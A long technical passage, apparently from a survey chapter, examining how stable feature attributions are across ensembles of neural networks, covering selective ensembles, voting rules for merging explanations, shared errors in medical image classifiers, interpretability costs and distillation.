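The two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 have average importances of 0.940 and 0.901, a difference $d$ of 0.039. Caraker and colleagues put $d/s$ at about 0.15, so $s$ is about 0.26. The rule then requires 2.71 / 0.15², or about 120 models. A pair with $d/s$ of 0.5 would need only 11.

In the experiment on this pair, the order flipped in 45% of comparisons between single models, in 30% between averages of 25, and in none between averages of 50. Under the rule, an average of 50 should still have a 14% chance of being wrong. But the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was probably the same one, which would explain why the order never flipped.

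The 5% in the rule is the chance that one ensemble has the wrong order. Two independent ensembles therefore disagree in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Reducing disagreement to 5%, the standard used in the previous section, would take about 170 models for the tumour pair.

Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating $d$ and $s$ from a pilot of five models, which is too few for the pairs for which the rule matters most. When $d/s$ is 0.15, the average gap in the pilot has a standard error of 0.45$s$, three times as large as $d$ itself. If the estimated gap were one standard error too high, the rule would give 8 models instead of 120. Their general advice is to use at least 25 models, which they say reduces flips below 1%, but 25 isn't enough for every pair either. In a credit-card dataset, two monthly bill amounts still changed places in 16% of cases with 25 models.

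### Boosted trees and neural networks

Most of the preprint's quantitative results concern gradient-boosted trees. If two features are correlated, whichever the first tree happens to split on removes much of their shared signal from the remaining error, leaving less for the other to explain. Caraker and colleagues express this as axioms about how often trees split on each feature, and assume that attributions are proportional to the number of splits. If the correlation is ρ, the attribution of the feature split on first should then be $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's.

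With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratio of splits was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The researchers call such figures order-of-magnitude predictions. They also checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This shows that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models. Neither the three-step proof nor the derivation of the size rule needs the tree axioms. The derivation requires only independently trained models and roughly bell-shaped variation.

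The preprint has no formula for the ratio for neural networks. The impossibility applies whenever two trained networks order a pair of features differently. This happened often in a test on the breast tumour data, which has 569 cases and 30 features. Among 20 networks, 87% of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 37% of pairs for boosted trees. Bensmail found a similar contrast between networks and trees on gene-expression data.

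To separate the networks' instability from the explainer's, Caraker and colleagues ran SHAP 20 times on one fixed network with a new background of 50 rows each time. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows only 4% were, so most of the instability came from retraining. The comparison covers a single small dataset, so the 87% figure may not be typical of neural networks.

### Merging explanation methods for one network

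Instead of explaining many networks with one method, you can explain one network with many methods and merge the results. This removes a different kind of instability. Suppose a feature's attribution is the sum of a shared value, a part specific to the network, a part specific to the method and a remainder, all independent. An average over M networks and E methods then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{network}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{method}}}{E} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{ME}$$

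Averaging the attributions from ten methods for one network divides the variance between methods by ten but leaves the variance between networks unchanged, so retraining can still change the explanation. Averaging one method's attributions over ten networks instead divides the variance between networks by ten and leaves the variance between methods unchanged.

Averaging over networks also differs in meaning from averaging over explanation methods. Networks trained from random seeds are samples from one procedure, so the mean of their attributions estimates that procedure's expected attribution. Explanation methods, however, define attribution differently. In the earlier example of the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients assign credits of 1 and 0, and the Shapley calculation assigns 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean, 0.75 and 0.25, reduces the disagreement but satisfies neither definition.

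In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), Rieger and Hansen argue that combining methods reduces variance and bias. They prove that the merged explanation is at least as good as the typical single method. The ambiguity decomposition gives the same guarantee if there is one right explanation and error is measured as squared distance from it. The merged explanation isn't guaranteed to beat the best method, but in their tests on a hundred samples the plain mean scored better than every method they considered, on all their measures.

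Equal weights can be a poor choice when some methods are much noisier than others. If two methods have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, their plain mean has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the first method alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce it to 0.8. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), Decker and colleagues choose weights that optimise a desired property of the explanation. They combined seven methods on convolutional networks to minimise how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The combination was more stable than any single method and than the plain mean. This is unsurprising, because the weights optimise the measure used in the comparison. The result also applies to stability under small input changes, not under retraining.

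*Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging with voting on ten methods. They divided each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, replaced the 20 most important patches with an uninformative value, and measured the network's accuracy on the masked images. Accuracy should be low if the explanation has found the patches the network needs.

Besides the Borda count, they tested three other voting rules. Reciprocal rank fusion gives extra influence to high ranks by summing the reciprocals of the ranks, usually after adding a constant to each rank. The Kemeny–Young method finds the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. The Schulze method builds a ranking from the pairwise majorities. The table gives the masked accuracies for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the best single method scored 0.34.

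| Merging rule | All ten methods | Selected methods |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.37 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 |

With all ten methods, no rule beat the best single method. The last column uses only the top few. Voting theory assumes that each ranking π is a noisy copy of a correct ranking π*, with a probability that falls exponentially with the distance $d(\pi, \pi^*)$ between them:

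$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\,\pi^*)}$$

Since nobody knows the correct ranking, Xu and colleagues used the merged ranking instead. They kept the smallest number of top methods for which a statistical test found the distances compatible with this formula.

They attribute the improvement to voting under the right assumptions, but their comparison changes both the selection of methods and the rule for combining them. It includes no plain mean of the selected methods, so the improvement may come just from dropping poor ones. In earlier experiments, plain averages of predictions also recovered once weak members were left out.

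Voting on selected methods did worse than the best single method on another ImageNet measure, which tracks whether the predicted class stays the same after masking. The study again marks lower values as better, and voting scored 0.37 to 0.43, compared with 0.34 for the best single method. On a set of skin images, however, both measures improved with voting. Masked accuracy fell from 0.52 to between 0.48 and 0.49, and the other measure fell from 0.59 to between 0.54 and 0.57. The first section's caveat about tests on altered images applies to all these figures.

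The theory also assumes that the rankings are independent, and explanations of the same network can't be. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by training separate networks on separate parts of the data and merging their explanations. They report no meaningful difference from training all the networks on the same data.

### Attacks on explanations

Some changes in explanations are deliberate. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that its heat map changes while the predicted class stays the same. The owner of a network can also alter the network so that its explanations show harmless features instead of the ones it really uses. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, call this "fair-washing". A lender could use it to conceal that its decisions depend on a protected attribute such as ethnicity.

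Rieger and Hansen report that merging several explanation methods makes a network robust against such manipulation, even if the attacker knows the network's weights and the methods used. This defence should depend on using methods that work in different ways. If an attack shifts only one of five attributions by 1, their mean shifts by 0.2. But if all five methods rely on the same gradient and the attack changes it, all five attributions can shift together, and averaging gives little protection.

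Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, describe attacks that Grad-CAM and similar explanation methods are still vulnerable to. They investigate a different defence, adversarial training, which includes manipulated examples in the network's training. Averaging over independently trained networks could also dilute the effect of one manipulated network, but not if the attacker controls every training run, as a lender hiding its own criteria would.

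## What do agreement and disagreement between networks tell us?

If independently trained networks agree, their prediction probably doesn't depend on the random seed, but it can still be wrong because networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. Disagreement is easier to interpret. In one set of experiments, ensembles were right only about half the time when their members' votes were close.

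### Are networks that agree with the consensus more accurate?

In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) compared the explanations of more than 80 image classifiers. For each image, they averaged the networks' normalised attributions to get a consensus. A network's consensus score is the average similarity between its attributions and the consensus. They computed attributions with SmoothGrad and with LIME, which hides random patches of an image and fits a linear model to the effect on the network's output.

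Networks with higher consensus scores were usually more accurate on test images. The table gives the correlations between score and accuracy.

| Images | Networks | With LIME | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Li and colleagues report positive correlations on all five datasets in the study. The scores hardly depended on which other networks contributed to the consensus. When the researchers rescored 16 ResNets with 20 committees, each including 10 to 20 other networks drawn at random, the new scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original ones.

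The bird dataset also includes hand-drawn outlines of the birds. The consensus matched these outlines better than any single network's explanations. Networks whose explanations matched the outlines better were more accurate, with correlations of 0.93 for LIME and 0.92 for SmoothGrad.

Allen-Zhu and Li's account of ensembles may explain why the consensus matches the object's outline so well. If one network recognises a bird by its beak, another by its wing and a third by its tail, the average of their explanations covers most of the bird. The consensus can then match the outline without showing how any of the networks recognises the bird. Matching the outline also doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful. If a network identifies ducks by the water around them, a faithful explanation highlights the water and matches the outline badly.

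The correlations don't show that moving a network towards the consensus would make it more accurate, because a better architecture could raise both accuracy and consensus score without either causing the other. The networks differ in much more than their explanations. With LIME, the consensus score was 0.59 for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 0.85 for DenseNet-161, a much deeper one from several years later.

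A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a network's attributions consist of a pattern that all networks share, with strength $s$, and an unrelated pattern of its own, with strength $n$. Their cosine similarity to the shared pattern is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + n^2}}$$

which is 0.71 if the two strengths are equal and 0.89 if the network's own pattern is half as strong. A poorly trained network may have a low score because its attributions are erratic. Making its attributions look like everyone else's wouldn't necessarily repair whatever made it inaccurate.

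The consensus also depends on what most of the committee has learned. If most networks relied on a misleading feature, the consensus would highlight that feature, and a network that ignored it would score low. A network that has learned a useful but rare feature would also score low, although it might add more to an ensemble than another typical network.

A real test would change the explanations and measure the effect on accuracy. Watson and colleagues' discriminator experiments come closest to this, and in them more similar explanations did not generally improve accuracy.

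### Errors that networks share

Networks trained on the same examples learn from the same mislabelled cases. They can also learn the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, networks with different seeds may all learn to identify cows by the grass.

Comparing the networks' error rate with their rate of disagreement gives an idea of how many errors they share. In a two-class task, suppose a share $q$ of all networks predicts class A for some input. Two networks drawn at random then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Now suppose the votes are calibrated, meaning that A is the right answer for a share $q$ of such inputs. A random network is wrong if it predicts A and the answer is B, or the reverse, which has the probability

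$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

The error rate therefore equals the disagreement rate. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, call this the generalization disagreement equality and say that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent naturally meet its condition. But an input that every network gets wrong in the same way adds only to the error rate, so an error rate far above the disagreement rate is a sign of shared errors.

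We can estimate a minimum for shared errors from the results of Black and colleagues. They counted the test inputs on which at least two single networks with different seeds disagreed, using 24 networks for each tabular dataset. If an ordinary ensemble errs on more inputs than this, some of its errors must be on inputs where the single networks all agreed. The last column below is the ensemble's error rate minus the disagreement rate. This difference is a minimum for shared errors if the ensemble gives the same answer as the single networks wherever they all agree.

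| Dataset | Inputs with conflicting predictions | Errors of an ordinary ensemble of 20 | Errors shared by all networks, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 25.3% | – |
| Warfarin | 9.8% | 31.2% | 21.4% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 17.8% | 9.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.1% | 8.0% | 1.9% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 2.5% | – |
| Colorectal tissue | 3.7% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

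For at least a fifth of the patients in the Warfarin dataset, every network predicted the same wrong dose category. The equality between error and disagreement clearly fails there, since the error rate is 31% and the disagreement rate can't exceed 9.8%. Shortcuts needn't be the cause, because two patients with identical records may need different doses, and no model could then be right about both.

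### Is agreement on a prediction a sign of a robust explanation?

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your explanations?*, developed a test of whether a network's explanation stays similar for similar inputs. They create a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}$ of slightly altered copies of an input $x$, keep only the copies that the network assigns to the same class, and compare the explanations. In a later version of the test, the robustness score is the average rank correlation

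$$\hat R(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{\tilde x \in \mathcal{N}} \rho\bigl(e(x), e(\tilde x)\bigr)$$

where $e$ is the explanation and ρ is Spearman's correlation. To keep the copies realistic, the program moves each input a little towards the centre of a nearby cluster of real examples. With the usual settings, it moves numerical features by about 5% of the distance. An applicant with an income of 52 thousand, near a cluster centre at 42 thousand, would get copies with incomes of about 51.5 thousand.

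The later paper, *Beyond single-model XAI* by Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), summarises the results of running the test on several networks together. The networks had different architectures but similar accuracy. They could detect whether an input lay in a region with robust explanations, and if it did, they also agreed on the prediction.

One possible reason is that robust explanations and agreement between networks both depend on the distance to a decision boundary. Far from any boundary, most networks give the same label, and their explanations may also vary less from one point to the next. But this result only supports inferring agreement on a prediction from robust explanations, not the reverse. The theorem and the Seizure results of Black and colleagues show that networks can agree on labels while their explanations have little in common. To find out whether networks agree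 on the reasons for a prediction, you have to compare their explanations directly.

In the 2025 paper, Vascotto and colleagues extend the approach to different kinds of model by averaging the attributions of a neural network, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier. The last of these assigns an input the most common class among the training examples most similar to it. If one model predicts the opposite class from the other two, they reverse the signs of its attributions before averaging, so that all three sets of attributions refer to the same class. Because the models reach their predictions in very different ways, their agreement is less likely to come from a quirk of neural network training. It could still come from errors in the training data, which all three share.

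### Selective ensembles

Selective ensembles turn disagreement into a rule for when not to predict. Black and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Train several networks, each with its own random draw of whatever varies in training, such as the seed.
2. Count the votes for the two most popular classes. Call the counts $n_A$ and $n_B$, with $n_A$ the larger, and their sum $N$.
3. Calculate how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each of the $N$ votes were equally likely to go to either class. This is a two-sided binomial test, with the p-value

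$$p = 2\sum_{k=n_A}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\frac{1}{2^N}$$

4. Return the leading class if $p$ is at most a chosen level α, usually 0.05. Otherwise, abstain.

With only two classes, the 5% level requires these majorities:

| Members | Votes needed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 0.0625 if unanimous |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 |

The test counts only votes for the two classes with the most votes. Suppose 12 of 20 networks classify a picture as a coat, five as a shirt and three as a pullover. The test compares 12 votes with 5, which gives a p-value of 0.14, so the ensemble abstains even though a majority chose "coat".

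The guarantee concerns the mode prediction, the class that networks from this training procedure predict most often. For any input, the probability that a selective ensemble predicts a class other than the mode is at most α. If ensembles abstain on a share β of inputs, two of them disagree on at most 2(α + β) of inputs, counting cases where only one abstains as disagreements. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.024, the limit is 14.8%.

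Outright conflicts should be much rarer, because they require two ensembles to have significant majorities for different classes. Even if networks are equally likely to choose either of two classes, an ensemble of 20 has only a 2.1% chance of a significant majority for a given class. Two independent ensembles then contradict each other in 2 × 0.021² of cases, or about one in 1,200.

In the experiments, selective ensembles with ten or more members never contradicted each other on a test input. Ensembles of five didn't either, but only because they always abstained. The next table gives the results for networks with different seeds. The last column is the share of all inputs that the selective ensemble got right divided by the share on which it made a prediction.

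| Dataset | Abstention, 10 members | Abstention, 20 members | Accuracy, ordinary ensemble of 20 | Accuracy of the selective ensemble when it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 29.1% | 16.5% | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| Warfarin | 5.0% | 3.1% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| Adult | 4.3% | 2.4% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 3.9% | 2.3% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.9% | 3.6% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
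| Seizure | 2.6% | 1.4% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Colorectal tissue | 3.2% | 1.9% | 93.8% | 93.9% |

Larger ensembles abstain less because they can detect smaller majorities. If each network has a 90% chance of giving the mode prediction in a two-class task, an ensemble of 10 abstains 26% of the time, while an ensemble of 20 abstains only 1% of the time.

The inputs on which the ensembles abstained were difficult. Judging by the published accuracies, the ordinary ensemble was right on roughly 50% to 58% of them on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, the tissue images, it was right on 89%, but that figure relies on the 93.8% accuracy for 20 networks, which is a full point above the accuracies for 5, 10 and 15 and may be a misprint.

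Consistent predictions can be wrong. The clearest example is Warfarin, where the selective ensemble was wrong 31% of the time when it made a prediction, almost as often as the ordinary ensemble. The guarantee is only that the ensemble rarely departs from the mode, and the mode can be wrong. Adding members brings the ensemble closer to the mode without making the mode more accurate.

### Conflicting diagnoses from medical images

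Lockfisch and colleagues studied the same problem with 1,500 networks trained on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. Even so, the share of test images on which at least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with one architecture to 50% for breast ultrasounds with another.

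They argue that choosing the best network is arbitrary because the networks' accuracies are statistically indistinguishable. For ResNet-50 on breast ultrasounds, accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points between seeds, but there were only 78 validation images and 156 test images. The best network had a test error of 9.6%. By the study's criterion, another network would need an error of 21.8% to count as clearly worse.

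That criterion requires two separate confidence intervals not to overlap, so it misses many real differences. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it compares two networks on the images that only one of them gets right. By this test, just 41% of the other ResNet-50s were indistinguishable from the best one on the ultrasound test images. But picking the best of 50 networks by its test results exaggerates its lead. The networks are probably not all equally good, but a hospital with so few images couldn't reliably identify the best one.

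The researchers then built ensembles of two, five and ten networks that made a prediction only if all members agreed. This improved accuracy on the images that received a prediction and usually made predictions more stable. Even so, every network gave some chest X-rays the same wrong diagnosis, which Lockfisch and colleagues attribute to systematic biases that the networks share.

The way the researchers handled training labels marked as uncertain in the X-ray data could be one source of such a bias. They counted these labels as positive for three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, and as negative for all others. If this rule is wrong for some type of image, every network learns the same mistake, and retraining with a new seed can't reveal it.

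Changing the architecture can reveal some shared errors. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced EfficientNet-B0 with the larger B4, they found images that all the small networks had misclassified but on which the larger networks disagreed. An ensemble of the larger networks could therefore flag those images for a doctor.

The larger networks were also more accurate and more consistent on two datasets. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and unanimity rose by 12.8 points. On X-rays, neither changed by more than 0.2 points, but 5.2% of the images moved from unanimous to disputed or the reverse. The architecture can therefore change which patients get a prediction that depends on the seed, even when accuracy and unanimity barely change overall.

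### Using the size of the margin

A vote count treats a network that is 51% sure the same as one that is 99% sure. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a score that uses the probabilities instead. For a two-class task with M networks, it is

$$c(x) = \left|\bar f(x) - \tfrac12\right| - \frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bigl|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\bigr|$$

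where $f_k(x)$ is network $k$'s probability for one of the classes, $\bar f(x)$ is the mean over the networks, and $v_1, \dots, v_S$ are slightly altered copies of the input. The score rises as the ensemble's average moves away from 50%, and falls if small changes to the input alter the members' probabilities.

For example, if three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the mean is 0.8 and the margin is 0.3. If their probabilities change by 0.05 on average between the input and its copies, the score is 0.25. If they change by 0.20, it is 0.10. A case goes to a human reviewer if its score is below a threshold. (One passage of the paper gives the rule the other way round, but its algorithm and results fit this version.)

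The experiments used fine-tuned language models as classifiers. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers kept 100 versions with similar accuracy and compared the average of all 100 with small ensembles drawn from them. In one task, BERT, a small language model from 2018, had to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. Without any review, the average of all 100 was wrong on about 17.4% of cases. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of cases sent to a reviewer would be at most 15 percentage points above this error rate, or about 32%.

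At that threshold, review missed about 40% of the errors made by a single network. It missed about 25% with an ensemble of three and about 15% with the full set of 100. Ten networks were enough to achieve most of the improvement. With an error rate of about 17%, undetected errors fell from about 7% of all cases to between 2% and 3%. Some of this improvement came from sending more cases to review.

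Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a small ensemble's score is likely to be close to that of the full set of models, but the guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. One term in the bound on the probability of failure is

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{M\epsilon_1^2}{8\epsilon_2^2}\right)$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the tolerated drop in the score and $\epsilon_2$ is the largest distance between any network's probability and the average. With the 0.01 tolerance from the experiments and a distance of 0.05, it takes about 740 networks to reduce this term to 5%. With ten networks, the term is above 1, so the bound says nothing.

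The researchers emphasise that consistent predictions can still be wrong. Their score can't detect an error that every network makes confidently and repeats for similar inputs. They also didn't set out to compare their review rule with every alternative, so its good results don't show how much the altered copies add to the margin.

### Agreement after the training data change

Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed can't show how much their predictions depend on the particular training examples. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) tested this dependence with several kinds of classifier in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*. Their main task was to assign deaths to one of five groups of causes, based on interviews with relatives. They trained the classifiers on 6,115 deaths and tested them on 1,726 from Dar es Salaam, Tanzania.

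They measured instability as the share of retrained models that gave a different prediction from the original, averaged over the test cases. The ensembles had 500 members and used subbagging, which trains each member on a random subset of the data, in this case half of the examples.

Subbagging made unstable classifiers much more stable, but it made stable ones slightly less so. The results for a decision tree depended on how much the data changed:

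| Change to the training data | Instability, single tree | Instability, subbagged trees |
|---|---|---|
| One example removed | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Resampled with replacement | 0.317 | 0.125 |

Removing one example hardly affects this tree, so there is little instability to average out. The ensemble adds variation because its members train on random subsets, and even 500 members don't fully average this out. When the data change more, the benefit of averaging outweighs the added noise. For other stable classifiers, such as linear discriminant analysis, larger changes to the data only removed the difference between the single model and the ensemble.

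Cases near a decision boundary often remained unstable after subbagging. One remedy is the inflated argmax, which returns several classes if their probabilities are close. With two classes, it returns both if their probabilities differ by less than $\epsilon/\sqrt{2}$, where $\epsilon$ is a setting. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, it returns both classes for probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, but only the first for 0.55 and 0.45.

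Combining the inflated argmax with subbagging most consistently reduced instability to near zero. But Edelhertz and colleagues counted two sets of predictions as fully stable if one contained the other. A method that always returned all five causes of death would be perfectly stable by this measure but useless. The inflated argmax did much less well under a stricter measure that penalises differences in set size. As with abstention, its results need to be reported alongside the share of cases in which the ensemble gives no definite answer.

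The same study also tested ensembles made from a Rashomon set of small decision trees. Computers can list every tree in such a set, which they can't do for the Rashomon set of a neural network. On the HELOC home-equity data, these ensembles reduced instability from 0.041 to 0.005, the same as subbagging. The set contained 5,497 trees, but they produced only 347 different lists of predictions for the test cases. Thousands of models can therefore agree simply because most of them are effectively duplicates. The researchers removed the duplicates and grouped the remaining trees into 50 clusters before taking a vote, so that the most common list of predictions wouldn't dominate.

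## What does an ensemble cost in interpretability?

An ensemble of neural networks is harder to follow and dissect than a single network, but its attributions can be more reliable. Whether it counts as less interpretable depends on what someone wants to do with the model.

### Following, explaining and dissecting a model

In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole computation. A small decision tree is interpretable in this sense, because a loan officer can trace an applicant's path through questions such as "Any missed payments?" to a decision. A neural network with thousands of weights is already too complex to follow, so combining ten networks loses little interpretability. Combining trees loses much more, because nobody can follow the votes of 500 trees.

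A weaker requirement is that a person can get a reliable attribution for one prediction. An ensemble can meet this requirement better than its members, because averaging makes attributions more repeatable.

Researchers who study a network's internal parts, such as the hidden units that respond to wheels, have more work with an ensemble. An ensemble that averages logits is one wide network whose members aren't connected until the last step. Ten members with 512 units per layer make 5,120 units per layer. Findings about one member may not apply to another, because each seed arranges the units differently and may lead to different features. A researcher can check whether a unit found in one member has a counterpart in the others, but explaining a single decision of the ensemble requires accounting for all ten members.

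### How hard is it to explain a vote?

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) measure interpretability by how long a computer needs to find an explanation in the worst case. They do not consider whether a person would understand it. One kind of explanation they study is the sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. For example, if a bank's model rejects everyone with two or more missed payments, an applicant's three missed payments are a sufficient reason for rejection.

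In the table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Task | One tree | Voting trees | One linear model | Voting linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether given features are a sufficient reason | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| Find the fewest features whose change could alter the prediction | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard |
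| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Harder still | Fast | Harder still |
| Compute Shapley values for the predicted class | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Two linear models are enough to make the first two tasks hard. Suppose each feature represents whether one number from a list is included. One model accepts a selection if its numbers add up to at least 100, and the other if they add up to at most 100. If both must accept, the ensemble accepts only selections that add up to exactly 100. Deciding whether it accepts any selection is then the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem that Bassan and colleagues use in their proof.

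Tree ensembles are more manageable when they have few trees. The methods for most of these tasks take time proportional to about $m^k$ for $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations of leaves, while 100 trees with three leaves each have about 5 × 10⁴⁷, although both ensembles have 300 leaves. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

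For neural networks, they find no such gap between an ensemble and its members. A program can quickly convert voting networks into a single larger network, and these tasks are already hard for one network. But they count a difference as a gap only if it grows faster than any polynomial, so explaining an ensemble of M networks could still take M times as long as explaining one member, or even M³ times.

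The results also depend on the members voting rather than averaging their scores. Averaging the scores of two linear models gives another linear model, which is as easy to explain as either member. Shapley values are also much faster to compute for averaged scores than for vote counts. They are hard to compute for the class that a linear model predicts, but for its score they are the contributions in the first section's credit table. Since Shapley values are linear, computing them for the average score of M trees takes only about M times as long as for one tree.

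### What an averaged explanation describes

Suppose two networks reject the same applicant for different reasons. For simplicity, both are linear in the two features below and give the average applicant a score of 1.00.

| | Debt | Missed payments | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −1.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Network B | 0 | −1.40 | −0.40 |
| Average | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The averaged attribution gives debt and missed payments equal weight, which is correct for the ensemble. If the applicant had average debt, the ensemble's score would rise by 0.70, from −0.40 to 0.30, which corresponds to a 57% probability of repayment, and the bank would approve the loan. But the same change would raise network A's score to 1.00 and leave network B's at −0.40, so the averaged attribution describes neither network.

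One objection to averaging is that it hides this disagreement. Two networks that each attributed −0.70 to both features would produce the same last row. In this linear example, their averaged score would also be the same function of the inputs as the original pair's. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on that function, so attributions of the ensemble's output would be the same for both pairs. The bank would have to look at the members' own attributions to see the difference.

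If the bank makes decisions with the averaged score, the hidden disagreement doesn't change why the ensemble rejected this applicant. But it matters if the bank plans to replace the ensemble with a single network, or if an analyst takes the attribution as evidence that networks trained on these data generally use both features.

Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of disagreement next to any averaged attribution. This measure can be the standard deviation across the networks or the share of networks in which a feature is among the top k. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.70 for both features, whereas it would be zero if the networks agreed.

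Each measure can miss part of how the networks disagree. In the earlier credit example, income had attributions of +0.40 and −0.50 and was among the top three features in both networks. Its top-3 frequency is therefore 100%, although its mean is only −0.05. The standard deviation of 0.45 shows the disagreement, but in a larger ensemble it wouldn't show whether the networks form two groups or one network is far from the rest. Plotting every network's attributions for the main features would show both the disagreement and its pattern.

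An averaged explanation can be quite repeatable even when single networks disagree strongly. If the M members are independent, the standard deviation of the average across new sets of networks is the standard deviation among members divided by √M. With 20 members and a standard deviation of 0.45 among them, it is 0.10.

Apicella and colleagues also advise treating inputs on which the networks substantially disagree as uncertain, instead of giving one unqualified prediction or explanation. This is practical only if such inputs are uncommon. On several of their datasets, the networks disagreed about the predicted class mainly on a small subset of inputs. But on CIFAR-10, at least two networks of similar accuracy disagreed on up to about half of the test images. Flagging every disagreement could therefore leave too many images without a clear answer, so a team needs to decide how much disagreement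 makes an input uncertain.

### The cost of explaining many networks

Explaining M networks takes about M times as much computation as explaining one, and some methods already require a lot of computation for a single network. Integrated gradients with 50 points on the path from the baseline requires 50 gradients for one network and 1,000 for an ensemble of 20. SHAP with 100 background rows and 1,024 feature subsets requires 102,400 evaluations for one network and about two million for 20.

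This takes little computation for small networks. In Ley and colleagues' experiments on the HELOC home-equity data, each network had only about 12,000 weights, so two million evaluations take about 25 billion multiplications, which a desktop processor can do in seconds. An EfficientNet-B5 image classifier needs about 10 billion operations for one evaluation, so the same explanation would take almost a million times as much computation.

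The combined method described earlier also makes noisy copies of each network, which multiplies the number of networks again. To reduce that number, Ley and colleagues suggest looking for a single network that reproduces the ensemble's output, either by averaging weights, as in model soups, or by distillation.

### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains one network (the student) to reproduce the predictions of a larger model or an ensemble (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* because predicting with an ensemble can take too much computation for a service with many users. They built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had shown that an ensemble could be compressed into a single model.

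The student learns from both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. *The Monkeytyping Solution to the YouTube-8M Video Understanding Challenge* (2017), which used the method to label videos, gives the loss as

$$\hat L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(p, \bar p)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $p$ is the student's prediction, $y$ is the true label, $\bar p$ is the ensemble's prediction, and λ sets how much the ensemble's prediction counts.

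The ensemble's probabilities carry more information than the label. For a picture labelled "cat", they may also show that it looks more like a dog than a fox. These differences are often tiny, so Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax, as in temperature scaling. *Knowledge Distillation via Weighted Ensemble of Teaching Assistants* (2022) explains that a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 5, the first section's probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for cat, dog and fox become 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so the relation between the wrong classes has more influence on training.

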